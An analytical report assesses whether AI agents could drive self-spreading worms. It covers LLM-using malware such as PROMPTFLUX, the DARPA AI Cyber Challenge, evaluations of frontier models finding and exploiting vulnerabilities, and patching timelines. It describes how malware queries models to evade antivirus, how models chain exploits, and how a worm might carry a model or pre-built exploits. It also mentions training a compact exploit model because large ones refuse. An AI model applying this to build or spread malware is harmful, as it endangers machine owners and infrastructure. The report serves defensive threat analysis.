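Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported the first malware that Google had seen using a language model while it ran. The example closest to self-changing code was PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in early June 2025. PROMPTFLUX asks Google's Gemini model for code that will get past antivirus software. One version asks the model every hour to rewrite the entire program while keeping the instructions for the next rewrite. PROMPTFLUX also tries to spread by copying itself to removable drives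 and connected network folders.

Google described "a new operational phase of AI abuse" and called such malware a significant step towards more autonomous and adaptive threats. But it concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and had shown no ability to compromise a device or network. The malware's developers had disabled the function that would replace the program with its rewritten version, and had limited how often it could call Gemini. Google then shut down the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

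Those findings support most of the sceptic's case against a difference in kind. Metamorphic viruses rewrote themselves on the infected machine two decades before PROMPTFLUX, without relying on an outside service. PROMPTFLUX did rely on one and carried its access key in its code, so the company that ran the service could cut it off. A language model may also introduce mistakes, and a copy that no longer works cannot spread. Even a finished PROMPTFLUX would have changed only its form, since its authors had fixed both of its ways of spreading. The best reply to the sceptic is that a model can write code its users never thought of, whereas an older metamorphic virus could only apply the transformations its author had built in. That might produce better disguises, but it would produce a new way of spreading only if someone also asked the model for one and gave it the means to test the answer.

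Google also described other malware that had reached real victims. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, queried an open-weight model for commands to gather system information and copy documents, then ran whatever the model returned. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But the requests were fixed, and the commands were ordinary ones for use after a break-in, which its developers could have written themselves. The same was true of PROMPTLOCK, a proof of concept for ransomware that had a model write its scripts.

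QUIETVAULT came closer to finding routes to other machines. It stole access tokens for two services that software developers use, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for other secrets. Stolen secrets can give access to more machines, as the passwords guessed by the Morris worm did in 1988. But QUIETVAULT sent what it found to its operators, and Google did not describe it using the secrets to spread.

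The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, emphasised how human attackers had used AI in the last quarter of 2025 to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware writing. Working faster could shorten the time between versions of a worm like Conficker, but people would still decide what each version could do.

### Who supplied the adaptation

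There was malware at every level of adaptation before language models, if we count the people behind the malware as part of it.

| Ability | Earlier example | Who or what did the adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The Morris worm searched each machine's files for the names of others | The program |
| Choosing from a stored list of exploits | The Morris worm, Nimda and Stuxnet | The program, within its author's list |
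| Changing the form of its code | Polymorphic and metamorphic viruses | The program |
| Turning a published vulnerability into an exploit | Later Mirai variants | People |
| Finding an unknown vulnerability | Stuxnet; the Mirai variant of November 2024 | People |
| Switching to another kind of route | Conficker B's passwords and USB drives | People, between versions |

A single copy of a worm therefore has routes that are roughly fixed in advance, but a worm family can gain new ones while its makers are still at work. Defenders have already faced outbreaks that gained new routes, and the record does not show that closing the original route was always enough. The speed of these changes depended on people. Conficker B existed by late December 2008, about five weeks after the first version, and the Mirai variant with the router exploit appeared eight weeks after the source code was published.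 An agent that could do this work itself would need only as long as its model took to find a way into the machine it was attacking, and defenders could not slow it down by blocking an author's updates.

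## Can AI systems find unknown vulnerabilities on their own?

In the outbreaks described so far, people found every new software flaw that a worm exploited. An agent that found its own would have to complete four tasks, and announcements that an AI has "found zero-days" often cover only the first or second:

1. **Find a bug.** The agent points to a mistake in the software that might let an outsider do something forbidden.
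2. **Prove that it can be triggered.** The agent produces an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing it.
3. **Write a working exploit.** The agent turns the misbehaviour into access or control, despite the protections built into modern systems.
4. **Use it on a live remote machine.** The agent may not know the machine's exact version or settings, and someone may be watching.

Many bugs cannot be triggered from outside, and many crashes never give an attacker control. An agent can do the first three tasks on its own copy of the software, where a failed attempt uses only time and computing power. The fourth task, the only one that adds an infected machine to an outbreak, happens on someone else's machine, where a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owner.

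### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was the largest competition for systems that do the first two tasks without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with a sister agency for health research. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, programs attacked one another with exploits on a purpose-built operating system. The new contest used real open-source software and did not require exploits. Competitors had to prove that a flaw could be triggered and then repair it.

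Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom were on the winning team, analysed the contest in *SoK* using the finalists' code and the organisers' database. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. For the final, the organisers put 63 vulnerabilities into widely used software such as curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They modelled most of these on past flaws but wrote them by hand, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. A few were real flaws that nobody had yet reported.

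Each team's system received the source code, the tools to build it, and test programs that fed data into particular parts of it. In some challenges it had 12 hours to search a whole codebase, and in others it had six hours to check a recent change and could see which lines had changed. Eight of the scored challenges contained no planted vulnerability, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

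The final ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not intervene in their systems during that time. Each system managed its own cloud servers, with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. Systems earned up to two points for an input that triggered a vulnerability and up to six for a patch, and both were worth less as the deadline approached. They also earned points for judging whether bug reports from other tools were valid, and for matching reports, inputs and patches for the same flaw. Wrong answers reduced a team's score, but only slightly unless they were frequent.

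### Combining language models with fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps the changed versions that reach new parts of the code. It doesn't need to understand the program. It works poorly when inputs must satisfy a strict condition. If a program accepts only correctly compressed files, for example, it will reject nearly every randomly changed file before running the code that comes after the check.

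All seven finalists ran many fuzzers in parallel and used language models to get them past such obstacles. A model would read the code where a fuzzer had got stuck and write a short script to generate an input that met the condition. In five of the systems, a model also searched for vulnerabilities directly, by reading the source code for suspicious places and trying to write an input that would trigger a flaw in one of them. Even a failed attempt could be useful, because the fuzzer could start from an input that was almost right and find the remaining change by chance. In three systems, the fuzzer's record of the code it had reached also guided the model's next attempt.

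To find out what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same 63 vulnerabilities. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The conditions favoured the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on the test programs that led to a vulnerability. The finalists triggered 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models.

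Fifteen of those 22 were in challenges that showed the system which code had changed. The models' clearest contribution was therefore to examine a small, marked piece of code. An agent looking for unknown vulnerabilities would usually have to search millions of lines with no hint, which is harder. An agent working from a newly published patch would have a hint much like the ones in the contest.

### What the finalists found

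DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced the results on 8 August. The systems had analysed 54 million lines of code. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the comparable figures for the semifinal.

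| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Other accounts of the final give success rates of 77% and 61%. Those percentages come from the ceremony, where Carney divided the same 54 and 43 by 70 planted vulnerabilities. DARPA later established that there had been 63 and corrected its announcement. The corrected text still refers in one place to "63 challenges", but there were 53 challenges. Each was a piece of software to examine and could contain several planted vulnerabilities or none. The organisers left five challenges unscored because they had not supplied the necessary test programs. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share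 of all 63. The 43 are 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

Carney's slides define the contest's best-known cost figure, $152, as the cost per successful task, not per vulnerability found. A task could be triggering a flaw, patching it, judging a report or matching related findings. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, and found 72 different vulnerabilities, some planted and some real. That is about $5,000 per vulnerability, which includes the cost of patching and of several systems finding the same flaw.

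The 18 real vulnerabilities are better evidence about unknown flaws than the planted ones, because nobody had designed them to be found. One project's maintainers had independently found and patched one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects, perhaps because they had more time to sort the findings than DARPA did before the ceremony.

The systems varied greatly in accuracy. About 95% of the submissions from one finalist, Shellphish, were correct, compared with 91% of Team Atlanta's and only 44% of those from Theori, which came third. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final, and another crashed after generating more than 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. An agent spreading without an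 operator would also be prone to crashes, and nobody would be there to restart it. But an outbreak with thousands of copies could continue even if most of them crashed.

### The follow-up on real software

The contest left open how well the systems would do on software without planted flaws. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important real projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid $830,000.

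The teams had to change their systems to do this. The systems had to handle a wider range of inputs in real projects than in the contest, and to produce reports that maintainers could read. Trail of Bits, which had finished second, built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices. That software usually comes as compiled code (instructions for a processor), which is harder for language models to interpret than source code.

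The follow-up answers the objection that the finalists could find only planted flaws, but the contest still differed from a real attack by an adaptive agent in other ways. In the final, the organisers supplied the source code and the test programs, and they accepted a crash as proof of a flaw. No system had to turn a crash into a way to gain access, break into a live host, avoid detection or copy itself.

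### From crashes to exploits

Google reported in November 2024 that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite before the flaw reached an official release. By early 2026, general-purpose models were finding many such flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found about 500 in open-source software. Opus 4.6 could do the first two tasks well, but in Anthropic's internal tests it almost always failed at the third, writing a working exploit without help.

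Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better at the third. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. It read the code, formed guesses about what might be wrong, and ran the program to check them. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers ran many copies, each focused on a different file. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

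Anthropic says that this work uncovered thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. Three of the published cases show how differently they would matter to a worm:

- **OpenBSD.** Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in this security-focused operating system that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. It came from a search of about 1,000 runs, which cost under $20,000 in all and produced several dozen other findings. A crashed machine can't run a copy of a worm, so this flaw is not a route.
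- **FFmpeg.** The model found a 16-year-old flaw in this video-processing software, which fuzzers had tested heavily. Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit.
- **FreeBSD.** The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker complete control of the server over the internet, without a password. Nobody helped after the initial request, and the work took several hours.

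Like the flaw WannaCry used, the FreeBSD flaw is in a network service, so nobody at the target has to click on anything. It was also unusually easy to exploit, because several standard protections happened not to apply. A worm that used only this flaw would reach only the FreeBSD machines that offered this service to the network, probably a very small share of all machines.

Linux was harder for Mythos Preview to exploit. It found several flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them because of the system's layered defences. It also wrote nearly a dozen exploits that give full control to someone who already has a limited account on the machine, each combining two to four vulnerabilities. These would not get a worm into a new machine by themselves, but if the worm guessed a user's password, they could turn access to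 that account into control of the whole machine.

Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with the earlier Opus 4.6 on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published Linux vulnerabilities. It selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. An agent could use this ability without finding any unknown vulnerabilities.

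The model did not always need source code. Carlini and colleagues had it reconstruct approximate source code from compiled programs, then search both the reconstruction and the compiled program for flaws. They say it found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and wrote exploits for some of them. This further weakens Rohlf's argument about remote systems, because an agent could study its own copy of a program without the source code. The agent would still have to discover how the target is configured.

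### False alarms and outside verdicts

Readers cannot yet verify much of this. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports, which readers can use later to confirm that it had the reports at the time.

False alarms are less of a problem for memory errors than for other flaws, because an automatic tool can confirm that a program has accessed memory it should not have. Carlini and colleagues say they had not yet encountered a false positive in FFmpeg, and that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6. No comparable tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that can be bypassed. For a broader check, Anthropic paid outside specialists to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed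 exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. That is a good result, but it does not establish a false-positive rate for the thousands of reports that nobody had yet reviewed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new classes of vulnerability.

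Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than in their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

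For a worm, the improvement in exploit writing matters more. If earlier models could already find many flaws, their difficulty writing exploits was what kept a worm from using those flaws to spread. A model that can write exploits also wastes less effort on false alarms, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

### GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either write working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

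OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled another 20 that were made public between June and August 2026. ThaiCERT gives Astra's peak success rate on these as nearly 40%. Astra may have scored lower because it was less familiar with the newer flaws, or because they were harder to exploit. While working on the newer flaws, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

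In separate tests with human experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a malicious file. It also combined several unknown flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of an operating system. Both are examples of the third task, but neither would let a worm spread as WannaCry did. The browser attack works only if a person or program opens the file, and the other works only if the attacker already has access to the machine.

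Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests under conditions closer to those a worm would meet. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, gave the model objectives to achieve on current software and devices, without planting any vulnerabilities. Some objectives required a new vulnerability, while others could be achieved by exploiting a known one. Astra achieved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found an unknown flaw in a widely deployed database system and wrote an exploit that runs commands on the server. Anyone who can reach such a server over the network could use the exploit, so a worm could also use it to spread.

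Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest category, and Irregular says the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened. The two may be using the word differently, since Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections in its own browser test. Evading detection would help an infection last longer, but Astra succeeded at it only 52% of the time, barely up from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

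### The 32-step network

Breaking into a network involves more than one exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completion of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts. That version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second network, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.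 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose steadily as the computing budget multiplied and had not levelled off. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A worm running on captured machines would need that much computing for every network it attacked, unless its copies could share what they learned.

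These tests include the fourth task, because the model had to act on running machines across a network. Experts had built the weaknesses into the network, so the model did not have to discover flaws in widely used software. AISI also gave the model its initial access. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say how it would do against well-defended ones.

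The table places the main results on the four-task scale.

| Test | Furthest task completed | Conditions that made it easier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Proving that a flaw can be triggered | Source code, test programs and mostly planted flaws |
| Mythos Preview on Linux | Working exploit, for use from inside the machine | Source code and a private copy |
| Mythos Preview on FreeBSD | Working exploit, for use over the network | Source code, a private copy and missing protections |
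| Astra on a database system | Working exploit, for use over the network | A test copy of the software |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | Use on running machines | Built-in weaknesses, initial access and no defenders |

No single one of these tests required a model to find an unknown vulnerability, write an exploit for it and use it to enter a defended machine belonging to someone else, but models have completed each of the four tasks in at least one test. It is still uncertain how often an agent could complete all of them in sequence while someone was trying to stop it.

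### Models that could travel with a worm

The strongest results come from models that run on their makers' servers. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced security abilities. Either company could cut off a worm that depended on its model, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. To avoid this, the worm would need an open-weight model that can run on the machines it infects.

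The AI Cyber Challenge provides little evidence about such models, since nearly all the finalists relied on commercial ones. Two teams adapted open-weight models, but only one used its adapted model in the final. The contest does suggest that a system can do well without the most capable model. Trail of Bits came second by avoiding expensive reasoning models and dividing the work into small steps for mid-tier ones. But those models ran on their makers' servers, and the team had an $85,000 cloud budget.

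In AISI's security tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best commercial ones in 2025. A later AISI comparison found a narrower gap, but covered progress only up to February 2026. AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even if they do, those models may be too large to run on most of the machines a worm captured, because the largest open-weight models need several specialised processors.

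Small models may already be useful for finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than searching an entire program for it, and neither produces an exploit. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models most clearly in writing exploits, so this may be the last of these abilities to reach a model small enough for a worm to carry. Guan and colleagues' worm didn't need to discover any vulnerabilities, because the flaws it exploited were already public.

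An attacker could avoid the size problem by using a large model to find vulnerabilities and write exploits before releasing the worm, which would carry only the finished code. Such a worm could be as small and fast as WannaCry and exploit many more vulnerabilities, none of which would have a patch. It would still be a fixed-exploit worm because its set of exploits would be complete before release.

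## Can defenders close vulnerabilities faster than agents can use them?

An adaptive agent could spread without finding any unknown vulnerabilities, because many machines still have flaws that their owners could have fixed weeks or years ago. Once a flaw is public, the agent has to produce a working exploit before owners install the patch. In tests, AI has cut the time needed to write an exploit to hours for some flaws, while many organisations still take weeks to install patches.

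### How attackers get in today

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report analyses more than 22,000 breaches from the year to October 2025, using data from police, incident responders and other contributors. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches where the entry method was known, up from 20% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploits overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

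*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers a narrower sample, the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025, but the share that began with exploits was almost the same, at 32%. SecurityWeek reports that the other ways in included voice phishing (11%), access left over from an earlier compromise (10%), stolen credentials (9%) and email phishing (6%). About two thirds of these intrusions did not begin with an exploit, so a patch would probably not have stopped the attackers' first step. An agent that can switch routes could try some of these other methods.

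Both samples cover attacks by people, who usually wanted to make money or gather intelligence and chose their victims accordingly. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Verizon's data end before the surge in AI vulnerability discovery. The figures are a guide to the weaknesses an agent would find, but we can't use them to predict how often it would succeed.

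### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Google's analysts track the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives it as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers started before the patch came out. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that they now do so routinely.

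That average could be negative even if attackers exploited most flaws only after a patch was available, because a few that they had used secretly for months would pull it down. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 vulnerabilities for which the security company VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks them down by age:

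| When evidence of exploitation first appeared | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after publication | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Owners who installed every patch within a month of publication would have patched before the first known attack in 304 of the 495 cases, provided a patch was available. The true number is probably smaller, since attacks may begin well before anyone notices them.

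Attackers still ignore most published vulnerabilities. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports about 248 new vulnerabilities a day, while the 495 exploited ones that VulnCheck counted amount to fewer than three a day. Garrity found that the number published rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number newly exploited rose only 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Garrity concludes that AI discovery has had a real but modest effect so far. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 it had seen in recent years.

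These counts are less reassuring about an adaptive agent than about current attackers. Human attackers may leave most flaws unexploited because writing a reliable exploit takes skilled work and only some targets are worth the effort. An agent that could write exploits easily would have less reason to be selective.

### How long machines stay open

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026. Owners have a strong reason to fix these flaws first, yet the 13,000 or more organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

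*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counted instances, where each instance is one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% stayed open with no fix expected. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it was only nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because an organisation has not fully fixed a flaw until it has dealt with every affected machine.

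Abbasi argues that defenders have far more to do than before, even though they have not slowed down. The number of vulnerability instances grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any previous year. He thinks only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for automated patching, but the data support his point that effort alone has not been enough.

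Suppose a worm in the epidemic model has a reproduction number (R) of 5 before anyone patches the flaw it uses. When 35% of the original machines are still vulnerable, R is 1.75 and the worm continues to spread. At 9%, R is 0.45 and the outbreak dies out. But a worm as contagious as Code Red, whose initial R Zou and colleagues put at 16, would still have an R of 1.4 at 9% and keep spreading. The unpatched share is probably larger across the whole internet, because Qualys sees only machines whose owners check them for vulnerabilities.

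Attack routes that have no patch can stay open even longer. Verizon found that half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions at companies' outside suppliers took close to eight months to fix. Only 23% of suppliers had fully dealt with accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

### How fast AI can turn a patch into an exploit

A patch helps attackers as well as owners, because the change in the code points to the mistake. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied how quickly Anthropic's models could use patches to exploit published vulnerabilities, also called "N-days".

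The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of the 21 Microsoft flaws in the tests. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* more cautiously describes the 18 as proofs of concept, which may trigger a flaw without giving an attacker control. The model produced the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. It then turned eight into full exploits, at a total cost of about $15,700. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 exploits written by human experts, found a median development time of 22 days, although those exploits targeted flaws that no patch had revealed.

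Mythos Preview took 18 hours to produce the eight exploits, according to SecurityWeek. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a managed fleet, and any required restart may not be forced until day 11. Anthropic calculates that the model would have finished before the first device received the patch.

These exploits, like the model's Linux exploits, would help a worm only once it had an account on the machine. Anthropic acknowledges that a real campaign would require further work. Anthropic's publicly available models could also write exploits, but succeeded less often.

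*FORGE* (2026) reviews several tests by other researchers, and their results depend heavily on the target. In an early test, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions. In a benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best agents exploited only 13%. In a larger study, a system called CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 vulnerabilities at $2.77 each. Many of its failures had little to do with exploitation. It ran out of time or money in 198 cases, and in another 110 it could not set up the vulnerable software, which an agent attacking a live machine would not have to do.

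Some apparent successes are not real. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), which describes CVE-GENIE, lists fake exploits among the recurring errors, and the system uses a second model to look for them. A worm would have a simpler check, since a fake exploit would not get it into the target.

Speed and cost are no longer much of an obstacle for the easier cases. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had agents reproduce published flaws in the Linux kernel. The average attempt cost $4 to $5 and took 19 to 34 minutes, depending on the configuration. Complexity was a bigger problem in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), which tested three agents on 80 web vulnerabilities. The agents handled flaws in simple code libraries well but consistently failed on services that had several connected parts and required a login.

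That result predates Mythos Preview, which did best in a more recent benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026). With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Turning the defences on reduced success substantially but did not eliminate it.

A low success rate may still be enough against a machine with many unpatched flaws. If an agent has a 13% chance of exploiting each of ten published flaws, and the attempts are independent, it will exploit at least one about 75% of the time. The attempts might not be independent, since a model that can't handle one complex service may fail on the others too. Each failed attempt would also make the agent easier to detect.

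*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports training a compact model to write exploits from public vulnerability records, because the strongest models are expensive to use for this purpose and often refuse. If compact models become good at this, a worm could more easily carry one and use it to turn new advisories into exploits.

### Writing a patch and installing it

AI also helps defenders write patches. The AI Cyber Challenge finalists took 45 minutes on average to produce one. On real projects, maintainers then have to check that the report is genuine and that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. After they release it, system owners may test it, then wait for a convenient time to restart their machines. AI can shorten the checking, but an owner may still need permission to restart a hospital's servers, for example.

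Maintainers are already struggling with the volume of reports. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs led curl and HackerOne to close bug-reporting programmes. Garrity counts only 126 published vulnerabilities from the 23,019 findings that Anthropic had announced by May 2026, and says that more than 150 findings had passed the company's disclosure deadline. That count probably understates the number of repairs, because one release can fix many flaws without a separate public record for each. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview.

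In June 2026, CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and defer the rest, partly because AI may leave them less time to react. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* explains that civilian agencies will have three days when a flaw meets three of four criteria:

- The affected system faces the public internet.
- The flaw is in CISA's catalogue.
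- An attacker can automate the exploit.
- The exploit gives the attacker enough control of the system.

Agencies have 180 days to adopt the new timetable, and The Record doubts that all of them have the staff to meet it. But at one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

This selectivity makes the deadline more realistic, but it depends on predicting which flaws attackers will use. Those predictions become less reliable when exploits are easier to write. Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws in Anthropic's test. An agent could also automate attacks that previously needed a person, which would move more flaws into the three-day group.

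Some machines will never get a patch because manufacturers eventually stop supporting their routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, as Microsoft had done with Windows XP before WannaCry. Owners must then replace these devices or shield them from attack, and CISA has issued a separate directive on them. Mandiant adds that organisations often forget they own such devices, can't run ordinary detection software on them and are reluctant to interrupt their service. Even on a supported machine, a late patch does not remove an intruder, so CISA requires agencies to check some systems for signs of a break-in before patching them.

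### Do bugs run out?

If AI could find nearly every flaw before attackers did, defenders would face fewer new exploits. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks this is possible. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) pointed out that fixing one flaw does little good if a program has a vast supply of others, because an attacker will find a different one. The fix helps only if it noticeably reduces the supply, or if the attacker would have found the same flaw. Rescorla found no clear evidence in vulnerability records that the supply was shrinking.

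Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) did find such evidence in OpenBSD. The rate at which people reported flaws in the system's original code declined slowly over seven and a half years, and 62% of the flaws in the study were already in the first version the researchers examined. A few flaws can survive for decades even in carefully audited software, as Mythos Preview showed by finding a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

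Ablon and Bogart estimated that, in a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of the unknown vulnerabilities in a private stockpile. At that rate, a defender who finds and fixes a flaw will seldom remove one that an attacker already holds. AI may raise the overlap, because attackers and defenders could use similar models to search the same code. Defensive searches would then be more valuable if patches followed quickly, but attackers would also be more likely to discover any flaw still waiting for a patch.

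The Firefox figures do not yet show that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, so the first search had evidently missed many. The supply could still be finite, since a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one misses. There would be better evidence that it is running out if a still stronger model searched the same code and found very few flaws.

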